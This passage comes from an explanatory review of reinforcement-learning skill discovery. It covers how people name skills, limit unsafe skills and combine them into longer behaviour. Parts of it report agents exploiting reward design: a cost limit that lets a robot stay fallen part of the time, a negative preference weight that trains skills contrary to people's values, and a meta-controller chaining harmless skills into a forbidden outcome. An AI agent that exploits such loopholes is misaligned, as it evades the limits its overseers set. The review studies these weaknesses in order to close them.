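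Earlier methods asked people which of two clips they preferred, and Hussonnois and colleagues argue that labels scale better. Let |C| be the number of categories, including the irrelevant one, and let p be the probability that a random clip is irrelevant. The other clips are spread evenly over the |C| − 1 wanted categories. A label reveals something about a wanted category with probability 1 − p, which does not depend on |C|. A preference question concerns one chosen category and is useful only if the first clip belongs to it and the second does not:

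q × (1 − q), where q = (1 − p) ÷ (|C| − 1)

This shrinks roughly as 1/|C|. The table lists its value for p = 0.5 and the number of useful answers per category if the person answers 1,400 questions, the number used in the robot experiments.

| Wanted categories | Label is useful | Preference is useful | Useful labels per category | Useful preferences per category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 19% | 350 | 131 |
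| 4 | 50% | 11% | 175 | 38 |
| 8 | 50% | 6% | 88 | 10 |
| 16 | 50% | 3% | 44 | 3 |

The advantage of labels grows with the number of categories, but so does the person's work, because a fixed number of labels has to cover more categories. The share of useful labels, 1 − p, can also be very small. With randomly chosen clips, only 2% of the labels for a one-legged hopper fell into a wanted category, which would be 28 out of 1,400. Hussonnois and colleagues used the network's guesses to choose which clips to show, and this raised the useful share above 50% for every robot.

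Hussonnois and colleagues tested the scaling claim in a circular room divided into 2 to 16 sectors, where each sector was a category. The quality of the preference-based method's skills dropped noticeably with four or more sectors, while SRSD's skills continued to cover the sectors evenly. On four simulated robots, SRSD generally beat the methods that used no human feedback, partly because the categories were the same tasks used for the evaluation. SRSD was clearly ahead of the preference-based method, which had the same kind of help, after further training on each task, but not when they tested the skills as learned.

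A program simulated the human labeler in all these experiments. For each clip, it computed the task reward for every category and picked the category with the highest score. It applied that label with a probability that rose with the score, and otherwise marked the clip as irrelevant. The program therefore needed an exact formula for every category, but labels are most useful when the designer has no such formula.

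The only test with real people used the circular room with four sectors. Hussonnois and colleagues labelled 400 clips themselves in about 20 minutes. Their labels disagreed with the simulated ones 30% of the time, partly because the labellers accepted paths that ended just outside a sector, but both sets of labels produced similar-looking skills. Each clip appeared as a still picture of a path. Judging whether a few steps of a cheetah's movement are running would probably take longer and cause more disagreement, especially among people who don't know the task.

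### Codes learned from labelled recordings

Ju, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Mutual Information for Language Conditioned Skill Discovery on Imitation Learning*, start with the most outside knowledge, since each of their recordings includes the robot's actions and a sentence describing the task. At every step of their method, LCSD, one network uses the sentence and the current state to pick one of 20 codes. A second network has to reconstruct the sentence's meaning from the sequence of codes. The policy learns to copy the recorded actions when given the code.

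In a simulated scene with a drawer and a tap, the robot succeeded in 60.2% of tasks, against 43.0% for a similar policy that received the sentence directly. On the CALVIN benchmark, where each sentence describes a single skill, using the codes was slightly worse than using the sentence, at 35.6% against 37.5%. The codes therefore helped most when a sentence described several actions that had to be separated.

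Ju and colleagues also counted which words were associated with each code. Code 19 was associated with turning the tap clockwise, but code 0 was associated with both turning a handle to the right and opening the drawer. They explain that the tap stands in front of the drawer, so the arm can do both in one movement. The arrangement of the scene therefore produced an entangled code even though every recording had a sentence. The word counts are also weaker evidence about behaviour than they seem, because the network that picks the code receives the sentence as input. It picks a code associated with "drawer" when the sentence mentions a drawer, whether or not the drawer then opens.

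### Is this supervised learning under another name?

Someone could object that these methods don't discover skills at all. LCSD is largely supervised learning, since its recordings contain the actions to copy and the system only has to find how to divide them into codes. In the other methods, the agent has to find the correct joint forces by trial and error, so these methods are closer to reinforcement learning with a reward that a person has partly written.

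The objection is right that the meaning comes from people. They supplied the words "north", "sidestep" and "running", and training attached them to codes. When a method designed around the object beats one that isn't, the experiment therefore gives little evidence about which is better at discovery. Comparisons between methods given similar help are more informative, and their results are less one-sided. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, METRA with a hand-written score was better than FoG at keeping the agent out of forbidden areas, where the score is easy to write, but worse at preventing flips.

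Even when a person supplies the category, discovery helps the agent find ways of carrying it out that nobody demonstrated. When Yang and colleagues trained an agent on CLIP's similarity scores alone, without METRA's reward, it learned only to hold still poses. The diversity reward significantly improved SRSD's results on the robots. RGSD's agent learned its backward turns by practising with codes other than the clips' codes.

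### What a repertoire of named skills leaves out

Hussonnois and colleagues acknowledge that their method learns only skills that are meaningful to people, which they consider desirable when the aim is aligned behaviour. One cost is that the agent may miss useful skills. Some behaviours that help with a task have no everyday name, like the push and jiggle that opens a sticking door, and a labeller who saw one in isolation might mark it as irrelevant. Yang and colleagues warn that giving unwanted states a score of zero can restrict exploration too much, which matters if the agent has to pass through an awkward posture to reach a good one.

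The second drawback is that an agent that practises only named behaviours can't learn unexpected ones, such as the backflips of DIAYN's cheetah. Eysenbach and colleagues argued for unsupervised discovery partly because it is hard to know which tasks an agent should be able to learn in an unfamiliar environment. The behaviours nobody thought to name may also be the most important for an overseer to find.

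Confining training to named behaviours also doesn't give every code a name. In SRSD, the 28 random numbers can change how a robot runs without changing the label "run", and a label that covers both a steady run and a reckless one has limited value for oversight. RGSD's network accepts any direction as a code, including many that are far from every clip.

The labelling screen that Hussonnois and colleagues built for their test with real people could recover some of what is lost. It has a button for adding a category, up to a preset maximum, so a person who notices an unexpected behaviour can name it, and the agent will then practise it. They have tried this only in the circular room, and they leave categories that change during training for future work.

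## How can discovered skills be kept within limits?

Even an agent that practises only named behaviours has many skill codes whose behaviour nobody has watched, and one of them may send the robot into a wall. An overseer therefore needs limits that also hold for unnamed codes.

Diversity rewards don't keep skills within limits, and they often favour harmful behaviour. DIAYN's reward is no lower for an easily recognised face-plant than for a run, and falling is easier to learn because it takes no balance. A robot can fall forwards, backwards or sideways and then lie in a distinctive position until the episode ends. Ending the episode as soon as the robot falls discourages this, because the agent loses the later rewards. Distance rewards give no reward for lying still, but they reward travel wherever it leads. In a simulated room with hazardous areas, LSD's skills spread over the whole floor,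 including the hazards.

A designer can limit skills during discovery by penalising the agent for entering certain states. Alternatively, people can judge the agent's behaviour while it learns, or a designer can restrict the finished skills when somebody uses them.

### A cost on unsafe states

Kim, Kwon and colleagues posed the problem of safe skill discovery in *Safety-Guaranteed Skill Discovery for Robot Manipulation Tasks* (2022), aiming for a set of skills that are safe to combine in later tasks. They warned that a large share of discovered skills can be dangerous because the methods encourage exploratory and dynamic movement. According to Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025), this line of work adds a safety critic that can learn from any constraint the user defines. A critic is a network that estimates what will follow from a state or an action,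 usually the future reward. The safety critic in *Learning to be Safe* (2020) estimates whether an action will lead to unsafe behaviour.

*From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar limit to a real four-legged robot. In its method, URSA, a code gives the average of certain features while the skill runs. If the features record which feet touch the ground, the code (0.8, 0.3, 0.8, 0.3) means that the left feet should be down 80% of the time and the right feet 30%, which might be a limp. A person can read such a code directly. In the main experiment, however, a network compressed the joint angles and torso height into two numbers that have no names.

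The designer also writes a cost c(s), which is zero or negative in safe states and positive in all others. A cost critic estimates the total that follows from state s under code z:

C(s, z) = expected value of c(s₀) + γc(s₁) + γ²c(s₂) + …, starting from s₀ = s

URSA tries to maximise the expected task reward V for each code while keeping the average features close to z and C(s, z) at or below zero. The policy's training objective is

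J = (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)V − λ₁(1 − λ₂)(distance from z − δ) − λ₂C

where δ is the permitted distance from the code. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the state and the code. When λ₂ is 0 the cost has no influence, and when it is 1 the cost is all that matters. The system can therefore be strict with one code and relaxed with another, although nobody has named either. URSA also keeps a store of 4,096 feature vectors, admits only vectors from safe states, and draws new codes from near the stored ones.

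A Unitree A1 robot collected five hours of data while learning to walk forwards. Grillotti and colleagues then disabled single joints or whole legs and gave the robot eight trials to find a skill that still worked. Their method, URSA, did better than the other methods for three of five kinds of damage on the real robot and five of nine in simulation. The real-robot results come from only two runs.

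These results suggest that the limit left enough variety for the robot to cope with a broken leg, but they don't show how well the robot stayed within it. Grillotti and colleagues don't report how often the robot fell, and none of their comparisons isolates the effect of the cost. The limit covered only posture, so an upright robot counted as safe wherever it went, and a person had to bring it back when it left the training area.

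### When safe steps pay for unsafe ones

A limit on total cost can allow unsafe behavior if safe steps can have a negative cost, because they offset the unsafe ones. Suppose a run has 95 safe steps at −0.1 each and 5 unsafe steps at +1 each. The total is −9.5 + 5 = −4.5, so the run meets the limit even though the robot was unsafe 5% of the time. Discounting doesn't prevent this. With URSA's γ of 0.995, the total is still about −2.4 even if the five unsafe steps come first.

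URSA's definition allows negative costs, and its forward-walking experiment, which produced the skills for the damage tests, used them. The cost there was

c = 0.7 − u

where u is a score for how upright the robot is, and a state is safe if u is above 0.7. Keeping the total at or below zero therefore only requires the discounted average of u to be at least 0.7. If u runs from 0 to 1, a robot that is perfectly upright for 70% of the time can spend the other 30% flat on the ground. The limit also applies to the state just after a fall, so the robot can't stay down indefinitely. But it could lie there for 71 steps, or about three and a half seconds, if it stood perfectly upright from then on. The robot did have another reason to stay up, because it earned its reward for speed only while u was above 0.7.

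Grillotti and colleagues closed the loophole in a second experiment, in which the code was a target forward speed and turning speed. The cost was the sum of max(0.7 − score, 0) over four posture scores, for the torso, hips, upper legs and lower legs. This cost is never negative, so its total over time can be zero only if every step is safe. Training still enforces the limit only approximately, because the critic is an estimate learned from 15-step rollouts generated by a model of the robot.

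Another option is to limit the probability that a run contains any violation, as Quessy, Richardson and East (2025) do in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*. If 20 runs contain 20 unsafe steps in total, 5% of the runs contain a violation when all the steps fall in one run, and 100% do when each run has one. A limit on average total cost would not distinguish these cases, apart from any effect of discounting.

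### Limits from human judgement

Hussonnois and colleagues object to safety-aware skill discovery because a cost function covers only the dangers its designer foresaw. They prefer to have a person watch the agent during training and respond to what it does.

Their first such method, Controlled Diversity with Preference (CDP, 2023), shows a person pairs of clips and asks which clip in each pair they prefer. It uses the answers to find regions people like, then learns skills that reach goals in those regions. They later wrote that this controls where a skill ends up but not how it gets there. For example, a humanoid could deliver a glass of water by carrying it on its back. In their test room, some CDP skills took undesirable routes to desirable goals.

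Human-aligned Skill Discovery (HaSD), their 2025 method, applies people's judgements to the whole route. A network learns a reward h for each step, chosen so that the clip with the higher total is the one people are likely to prefer:

P(clip 1 preferred) = e^(H₁) ÷ (e^(H₁) + e^(H₂))

H₁ and H₂ are the clips' totals. If they are 2 and 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers clip 1 is 73%. The agent's reward adds h to LSD's diversity reward:

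r = diversity reward + α × h(s, a)

The weight α controls the penalty for unwanted behaviour but doesn't limit how much of it occurs. Suppose a short cut through a hazard gains 1.5 in diversity reward and loses 5 in h. With HaSD's α of 0.2, the agent gains 0.5 overall and takes the short cut, while with an α of 0.5 it would lose 1 and go round. Finding good weights is a separate problem, and *SLIM* (2024) uses several critics to combine the rewards for a robot arm's skills with little tuning.

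Hussonnois and colleagues also trained a version that takes α as an input, so a user can choose the trade-off after training. It worked for values of α between those used in training, but not for values outside that range.

HaSD was tested in a circular room with four hazardous areas. A meta-controller had to reach random goals using the learned skills, choosing a skill at every step, and received no information about the hazards. The table gives averages over 1,000 goals and nine seeds. SMERL, one of the comparison methods, maximises a reward first and diversifies its behaviour second.

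| Source of the skills | Goals reached | Average safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| LSD, no human input | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| HaSD | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| SMERL with the true reward | 75.6% | 9.5 |
| SMERL with learned preferences | 68.9% | 3.9 |
| DIAYN, no human input | 23.9% | 23.9 |

HaSD's skills had a 44% lower cost than LSD's and reached almost as many goals. The skills therefore stayed partly within limits when another policy recombined them, but the cost was still well above zero. SMERL with learned preferences had the lowest cost but missed almost a third of the goals.

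The evidence from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot environments, is more mixed. Five robots, from a simple point to an ant, learned skills in a square room with four hazards. For the point and the racing car, HaSD balanced covering the room and matching the preferences better than LSD did. For the car, the four-legged robot and the ant, LSD failed to learn useful skills. These robots covered little ground and incurred little safety penalty under LSD, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether HaSD made them safer. Under HaSD, they relied mostly on the preference reward. In a second room, HaSD's robots pushed a box over more of the floor than LSD's did, but this measures usefulness, not safety. Hussonnois and colleagues plot coverage against a preference score and don't report how often the robots entered a hazard.

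Most of these experiments used a formula instead of a human. In the hazard room, the formula subtracted 100 for each step in a hazardous area, which is probably a clearer signal than people would give. With only 40 comparisons in the circular room, HaSD matched the preferences about as well as LSD. The authors also made 1,400 comparisons themselves in about an hour, and the reward learned from those comparisons gave results similar to the formula's.

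Hussonnois and colleagues also found that a negative α can produce skills contrary to people's values, and they recommend keeping α positive. The learned reward h ranks behaviour from best to worst, so reversing its sign rewards the agent for what people liked least, while the diversity reward encourages it to find many ways of behaving like this. Hussonnois and colleagues don't say how harmful the resulting skills were. Anyone who can retrain the agent could make this change without collecting new feedback, so the preference data needs some protection.

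A later method avoids training a separate reward network. Luan, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLIE*, have a person mark short clips as good, neutral or bad. The agent then estimates how desirable any state is from its distance to the nearest state with each label, and multiplies its diversity reward by a weight between 0 and 2. Suppose a state lies at distance 0 from a bad example, 2 from a neutral one and 3 from a good one. Its weight is

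(0 × e⁰ + 1 × e⁻² + 2 × e⁻³) ÷ (e⁰ + e⁻² + e⁻³) = 0.20

The agent receives a fifth of the usual reward in bad states. It therefore gains little from going to them, but it isn't penalized for passing through them to reach better states.

The distances between states have to reflect differences people care about. A robot standing and the same robot lying in the same place may differ only in a few joint angles, so Luan and colleagues measure distance in a learned space that keeps successive states close together. They also prove that, with unlimited labels, the method's error rate is at most 2P − 1.5P², where P is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve. If P is 5%, the method could misjudge up to 9.6% of states. They report that COLLIE learns skills that avoid hazards and needs little feedback to do so.

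### Limits at the time of use

A filter can check a skill's actions before the agent takes them. Learning to be Safe, for example, first trains a safety critic and then uses it to restrict the agent's actions on a new task. Filtering can change a skill's behaviour, so a name that described the skill accurately before may need to be tested again.

Before 2025, the most detailed results for skills came from Slack, Chow and colleagues (2022), in *SAFER*. They learned codes from recordings of a robot arm. Earlier methods had trained only on good recordings, on the assumption that the resulting codes would produce good behaviour. Slack and colleagues point out that a network that has never seen an unsafe action may still give it a high probability. SAFER therefore trains on both kinds of recording and maximises

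log p(safe action) − λ × log p(unsafe action)

plus a term that keeps the model's internal variables well behaved. The probabilities depend on the state and on a safety variable, a vector that a network infers from the last few camera images. Such context can matter because the same movement can be harmless in one task and dangerous in another. A household robot can drop a sponge, but not a hot iron pot.

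SAFER also allows only codes between −η and η, because more probable actions have codes closer to zero. Slack and colleagues prove that some η admits only safe actions, provided that a safe action always exists and that training succeeds. In practice, they chose η so that at most 15% of the recorded actions within the range were unsafe.

The tests used tasks based on the game Operation, in which the arm has to lift an object out of a container without touching the sides. The table shows the number of violations during 50,000 steps of learning on each of six tasks, followed by success rates. PARROT is an earlier method that learned only from good recordings.

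| Task | Violations, no prior skills | Violations, PARROT | Violations, SAFER | Success, PARROT | Success, SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,045 | 6,332 | 610 | 0% | 21% |
| 2 | 876 | 307 | 51 | 13% | 87% |
| 3 | 1,055 | 13 | 10 | 26% | 89% |
| 4 | 2,736 | 541 | 455 | 16% | 28% |
| 5 | 2,188 | 2,414 | 1,707 | 34% | 54% |
| 6 | 756 | 932 | 7 | 6% | 83% |

Over all six tasks, SAFER broke the rule on 0.9% of steps, compared with 3.5% for PARROT and 3.2% for an agent that started without skills. The overall difference is large, but on tasks 3 and 4 it was small compared with the variation between runs. On task 1, PARROT's codes made the arm touch the container three times as often as it did without skills, which supports the warning about good recordings. SAFER's main drawback is that it needs labelled examples of unsafe behaviour, which may be hard to get for a robot in a home.

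Quessy and colleagues propose using skill discovery to generate such examples in a simulator. They used the resulting recordings to train a planner, which estimates whether a planned movement will leave the set of states classified as safe. Such a filter can also be too strict. In separate tests with recordings from hand-written controllers, an agent with fewer than 125 recordings never reached the goal in the simplest task. Each failure shrank its set of safe states, until it stayed at its starting point. When the system discarded recent unsuccessful runs, 25 recordings were enough. Quessy and colleagues plot the agent's reward, but not how often it broke the rule.

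### Why deleting a code may not be enough

The simplest limit is to delete a harmful code from the meta-controller's list. Suppose code 3 makes a robot arm sweep a cup off a table. Without code 3, the robot will probably break fewer cups, but it may still break some for three reasons.

Removing one code may not remove a behaviour, because another code may have the same effect. A discriminator rewards codes for visiting different states, so codes 3 and 9 could both break a cup as long as the arm finishes in a different position for each. With continuous codes, removing a single vector has almost no effect if nearby vectors produce nearly the same behaviour.

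A sequence of individually harmless codes can also produce the forbidden result. If code 5 pushes a cup ten centimetres to the left, running it once is safe when the cup is in the middle of the table, but running it four times may push the cup over the edge. A meta-controller rewarded for clearing the table may learn this sequence once code 3 is removed.

Finally, the same code can act differently from a new starting position. Quessy and colleagues trained four codes in a small environment where the agent had to reach a goal without hitting a block, and used one of them to produce their successful runs. When they started the agent at random places instead, all four codes produced collisions, so deleting every code that ever hits the block would have left none. Some of the random starts may have been too close to the block for any policy to avoid it, and the paper gives no collision rate for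 each code.

Deleting a code works best when the harm requires a behavior that only that code produces, such as gripping hard enough to crush a cup. To check this, one can delete the code, retrain the meta-controller, and count how often the harm still occurs. For codes learned from video, the usefulness of deletion depends on how consistently a code keeps its meaning across scenes.

### What a limit requires people to know

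To delete the right codes, a person has to know what each one does from every starting position and in every sequence. The other limits require much less knowledge of the codes but more information of other kinds.

| Limit | What people provide | What they must know about a code | Reported violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost on states (URSA) | A formula for safe states | Nothing | No count |
| Preferences (HaSD) | Judgements of clips | Nothing beyond the clips | Average cost of 6.7, against 12.0 for LSD |
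| Safety variable and bounded codes (SAFER) | Recordings with unsafe actions marked | Nothing | 7 to 1,707 in 50,000 steps |
| Deletion | A list of forbidden codes | What it does from every start and in every sequence | Collisions from all four codes after random starts, no rate |

The language prompts that narrow discovery in LGSD also work without knowledge of the codes, since they describe states.

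HaSD reports an average cost after training in a simple room, while SAFER reports violation counts during training, so their figures can't be compared. It would be more useful to report the share of runs in which each code breaks the limit from starting positions that the agent didn't train on. It takes about 300 runs without a violation to be 95% confident that a code's violation rate is below 1%. URSA aimed for 512 distinct skills and ran each for 12.5 seconds at a time, so testing them all would take about 530 hours, compared with five hours of training. A simulator could do this much faster, but its results would be valid only if the simulated robot falls in the same situations as the real one.

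## Can discovered skills be combined into longer behaviour?

Testing every skill on its own would leave sequences of skills untested. A robot with 512 skills can run them in 262,144 different ordered pairs, and not even a simulator could cover all the longer sequences. An overseer therefore has to work out what a sequence will do from what its skills do. This requires what Klissarov and colleagues call modular skills, which an agent can reuse without regard to how they work inside, and compositional skills, which an agent can recombine to solve more complex problems.

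An agent can combine skills by using a meta-controller to choose each skill during execution, by simulating whole sequences in advance, or by matching the states where one skill ends to the states where another can start. These approaches differ in what a person can inspect to understand the behaviour.

### Picking a code every few steps

DIAYN's meta-controller picks a skill every k steps, using the same observations that the skills receive. The cheetah, with k at 10, runs on a track with hurdles 25 centimetres high at three-metre intervals. The ant, with k at 100, starts in the middle of a square with four-metre sides and has to visit the corners in order, finishing at the corner it reached first. It earns a reward of 1 each time its centre of mass comes within half a metre of the correct corner, up to a total of 5. On both tasks, the learning curves of the agent with skills rose above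 those of three non-hierarchical algorithms, one of which had an exploration bonus.

Episodes last at most 1,000 steps, so the ant's meta-controller makes at most ten choices. Someone who had watched every skill could easily translate the chosen codes into a description such as "curve left, curve left, curve right". But the meta-controller chooses each code only when the previous skill ends, so the description is a record of what happened, and nobody could have checked the full sequence beforehand.

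The cheetah's log is harder to interpret. A person names a skill after watching it for a whole episode, but the meta-controller runs it for only ten steps, starting from whatever posture the previous skill ended in. Ten steps of a skill called "backflip" might be only the push-off, which could be a good way to start a jump over a hurdle, so the log could list a backflip when the cheetah only jumped.

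Eysenbach and colleagues also tested a point that moves around a box with 25 evenly spaced goals. The reward rose with the number of skills. The skills covered the box so well that the meta-controller needed to choose only one to reach a goal. The name of that skill would therefore describe the whole behaviour, but the experiment gives no evidence about combining skills.

### Planning with a model of each code

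Sharma and colleagues use DADS's skill-dynamics model, which predicts the next state under a given code, to plan in five steps:

1. Draw a number of candidate plans, each a short list of codes, scattered around a current best guess.
2. Simulate every candidate with the model, holding each code for a fixed number of steps.
3. Add up the task reward that each simulated path would earn.
4. Move the best guess towards the candidates with high rewards, and repeat from the first step a few times.
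5. Run the first code of the result in the environment, then plan again from the state it reaches.

The fourth step is a weighted average. If candidate k uses code z_k and earns reward r_k, the new code is

z = Σ w_k z_k, with w_k = e^(c·r_k) ÷ Σ e^(c·r_j)

where c is a constant. Suppose c is 1, and one candidate with code 0.8 earns −2 while another with code −0.2 earns −3. The weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the new code is 0.53. Neither candidate used that code, so averaging makes sense only if codes that lie between two others produce behaviour that lies between theirs.

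When the simulated ant's codes were made of two continuous numbers, the direction of its path changed smoothly as the code changed. Sharma and colleagues call the space of codes "semantically meaningful" on that basis. They had limited the model to the ant's position on the floor, so the codes could hardly differ in anything except the route. Within that limit, a person can read a code as a heading, even without a word for it.

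Because this kind of plan is made before the ant moves, a person could draw the model's predicted path on a map of the room and check it for problems. The model predicts only position in this case, so the map would not show whether the ant will cross the room upside down. The planner also revises the plan after every code, so only the first part is sure to run as drawn.

Errors in the model build up along the path. Klissarov and colleagues point out that a model of long behaviours reduces this problem because it covers the same time in fewer predictions. The DADS model gets only some of this benefit, because it predicts a single step at a time. Four codes held for ten steps each take 40 predictions, each starting from the previous predicted state.

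Sharma and colleagues tested the planner on goals scattered over a square 30 metres wide. Without any training on the task, it kept the ant closer to its goal, averaged over the episode, than a method that plans with a model of single actions, even when that method had trained on the test goal. When the ant earned reward only on arrival, the planner still did about as well for goals up to roughly 20 metres away.

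Sharma and colleagues then gave the same kind of meta-controller either DIAYN's skills or DADS's skills. It learned to steer the ant to a goal with DADS's skills but failed with DIAYN's, although both methods had been set up to focus on position. They attribute the difference to how much the outcome of each skill varied. When they ran one DIAYN skill repeatedly, the ant ended up in widely scattered places, while a DADS skill took it along nearly the same path each time.

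This seems to contradict the success of DIAYN's ant at reaching its waypoints, but the two tasks differed in scale. Each waypoint was four metres from the next, while Sharma and colleagues' goals could be more than 20 metres from the start. Scattered outcomes matter less over a short distance. Sharma and colleagues thank Eysenbach for helping them reproduce DIAYN, so it is less likely that they made a simple mistake in running it.

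A skill that ends in about the same place on every run helps both a human reader and a meta-controller, because they can predict where the next skill will begin. If the end point differs on every run, no name for the skill can specify that starting point.

### How errors add up

If a plan consists of five skills, each of which does what its name describes 90% of the time, and failures are independent, all five succeed with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. The table extends the calculation to ten choices, the most the ant's meta-controller makes in an episode, and to the cheetah's 100.

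| Skills in the sequence | Chance that all succeed at 90% each | Success rate each skill needs for a 90% chance overall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 97.9% |
| 10 | 35% | 99.0% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 99.9% |

Skill failures are rarely independent. If five skills each work 90% of the time and all fail in the same runs, say because the floor is slippery, the sequence also works 90% of the time. If no two fail in the same run, it works only 50% of the time.

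An agent that detects a failure can also try again. If each attempt has the same 90% chance of success, allowing one retry per skill raises the success rate to 99% for each step and 95% for the whole sequence. A meta-controller that observes the current state can learn to retry, which is probably why the cheetah gets over its hurdles at all.

These calculations assume that the 90% figure still applies in the middle of a sequence. In the invented test of code 7's name, the code pushed a block left in 95% of rollouts when the gripper started on the block's right and in 10% when it started anywhere else. If the skill before it leaves the gripper on the right only half the time, the push succeeds in 52.5% of sequences. Further practice at pushing from the right would hardly change that figure, because most of the failures happen when the earlier skill leaves the gripper somewhere else.

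### Matching ends to starts

Options address this problem directly, because their start sets and stopping rules show whether one can follow another. *From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2018) builds symbols for planning from these conditions. In the block example, the symbol "gripper on the right of the block" would stand for the states from which code 7 works. A planner would look for a skill that ends in one of those states and place it before code 7.

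Such a plan is the easiest of the three kinds to check because it includes the reason for each step. For example, a reader can see that the reaching skill comes first because the push needs the gripper on the right. But the symbols are derived from the skills, so if the states from which code 7 works have nothing in common that a person would recognise, the symbol for those states has no clear meaning either.

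The conditions are also hard to learn, especially the end conditions. In *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery*, Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) cut recordings of two computer games into skills and trained classifiers to recognise where each skill can start and where it ends. They scored the classifiers by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means finding every case without false alarms. In Craftax, a simple two-dimensional crafting game, the classifiers scored 0.88 for starts and 0.53 for ends. In Minecraft, which is three-dimensional and seen in first person, they scored 0.86 for starts and 0.11 for ends.

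The Minecraft classifiers that predict when a skill ends had an overall accuracy of 96.5%, but ends are rare, so a classifier that almost always predicts "not finished" is almost always right. When the classifiers did predict an end, they were correct about 3% of the time on average across skills. Skills taken from scripted labels gave equally poor results, so the difficulty isn't specific to discovered skills. Harvey and colleagues stopped using learned ends in Minecraft and let each skill run for up to 64 decisions. Their agent can check whether a skill is allowed to start, but not whether the previous skill has finished.

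### Codes that change several things at once

It is harder to match the state where one skill ends to a state where the next can start when a skill's code changes more than its label describes. Hu, Stone and colleagues (2024) give the example of an agent that practises driving in *Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. If one code sets the speed, steering and headlights together, the agent can't switch on the lights without also changing course. They call such codes entangled.

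Their method, DUSDi, splits the state into factors, such as speed, steering and lights, and splits the code into one component for each factor. The objective is

sum over i of [ I(Sⁱ; Zⁱ) − λ × I(S without Sⁱ; Zⁱ) ]

where Sⁱ is factor i, Zⁱ is its component, and λ is 0.1. Two discriminators estimate the two terms for each component. One guesses the component from its own factor, which earns reward, and the other guesses it from all the other factors, which costs reward.

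Hu and colleagues keep λ below 1 because some factors can't change alone. An agent that moves an object with a tool has to move the tool too, and a heavy penalty could make it leave the object where it is. But a light penalty gives the agent only a weak incentive to avoid entangled skills. Suppose the steering component has two settings. If it changes only the steering, its reward is log 2 = 0.693 nats. If it also flips the headlights every time, its reward is 0.693 − 0.069 = 0.624 nats, only a tenth less.

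Splitting skills into separate components would greatly reduce the work of naming them. With three components of five settings each, an agent has 125 combinations, but a person needs only 15 names. Because the components run at the same time, their names together describe a single moment, such as "fast, left, lights on".

To check the separation, Hu and colleagues compared DUSDi with agents that had the same code components but trained on DIAYN's objective. They measured disentanglement, which is high when each component predicts only one factor, and informativeness, which is how well all the components together predict the factors. Both scores are averages over three seeds.

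| Environment | Disentanglement, DUSDi | Disentanglement, DIAYN's objective | Informativeness, DUSDi | Informativeness, DIAYN's objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point that collects ammunition and shoots | 0.864 | 0.016 | 0.897 | 0.821 |
| Ten agents and ten stations | 0.705 | 0.002 | 0.849 | 0.791 |
| Simulated household robot | 0.833 | 0.017 | 0.854 | 0.752 |

DIAYN's objective produced codes that were nearly as informative as DUSDi's, but the information was spread over all the components, so a good deal about the state could be predicted from the whole code but almost nothing from one component.

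Hu and colleagues then froze the skills and trained a meta-controller to use them on 13 tasks in four environments, with a reward for each task. DUSDi learned faster and earned more reward than earlier methods on tasks that required controlling several things at once, so separating the skills helped there. It performed about as well as those methods on a simulated walker, which Hu and colleagues expected because those tasks only involve moving the body from place to place.

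DUSDi needs a state that is already split into factors. In the environment with ten agents, Hu and colleagues replaced that state with camera images and an encoder that separates objects, and the method did about as well on two tasks. With real scenes, someone would still have to work out which object each part of the encoder's output describes.

Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025) object in *Focused Skill Discovery* that DUSDi's penalty doesn't directly measure side effects. It measures whether the other factors reveal the component. If a robot arm knocks over a cup whichever way it moves a block, the fallen cup doesn't reveal the component, so the penalty is zero.

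Their alternative assigns each skill one or more target variables and counts the other variables whose values differ between the start and the end of the skill. The reward is the usual skill reward, computed only on the target variables, minus a penalty that is positive whenever another variable has changed. The agent now loses reward on every run because of the cup. They added this to DIAYN, to the older method VIC and to the distance-based method LSD. They ran every possible chain of skills up to a given length and report that the new skills reached three times as many states as the originals. They also report better results than DUSDi on two tasks where the agent had to avoid side effects.

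When a skill has few side effects, a description such as "moves the block" leaves little out. But the penalties that Colaço Carr and colleagues add to DIAYN, VIC and LSD compare only the starting state with a later state, and only on listed variables. A robot could shove somebody aside on its way to the stairs, and the shove wouldn't count as a side effect if the person then returned to the same spot, or if the list didn't include people.

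Another approach, SkiLD (Wang et al., 2024), encourages skills that make particular variables interact. A skill might then bring a tool into contact with an object, which fits a name such as "hammer the nail" better than a change in one variable does. Colaço Carr and colleagues note that SkiLD improves control over those variables but doesn't penalise side effects on the others.

*End-to-end learning of reusable skills through intrinsic motivation* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2020) gives each skill a code made of a sequence of letters. Each added letter divides a skill into narrower ones, as "moving forward" might divide into walking and running. The agent adds letters to a skill only when its discriminator recognises the existing letters about 90% of the time. Part of the reward for skill (0, 1, 0) comes from staying within the states that skill (0, 1) covers. If this works, a name for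 a shorter code also describes every longer code that begins with it, so a reader can choose how much detail to use.

### Grammars for recorded behaviour

Harvey and colleagues' method, HiSD, starts with the long behaviour and looks for its parts, whereas the agents so far start with skills and combine them. HiSD takes recordings of observations without actions, rewards or labels, and a person sets the maximum number of skills.

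In the first stage, an algorithm assigns each frame to a numbered skill. It favours grouping frames that look alike and penalises a change of skill between neighbouring frames. It then merges each run of the same skill into one symbol, which turns a recording into a short string. In the second stage, the Sequitur algorithm compresses the strings of all recordings together. It creates a rule for any pair of symbols that occurs twice and removes any rule used only once.

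For example, suppose two recordings are "wood, table, pickaxe, stone" and "wood, table, pickaxe, wood". Sequitur first makes a rule A for "wood, table", then a rule B for "A, pickaxe". A now occurs only inside B, so Sequitur removes A and expands B to "wood, table, pickaxe". The recordings become "B, stone" and "B, wood". A person might call B "make a pickaxe", using the names of its parts to name the longer behaviour.

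Harvey and colleagues used a planning program to make 500 recordings for each of four Craftax tasks. They removed monsters, hunger and darkness from the game and let the camera show the whole map. For Minecraft, they used 500 recordings of an existing agent that wandered, made mistakes and stopped once it had collected two blocks of stone.

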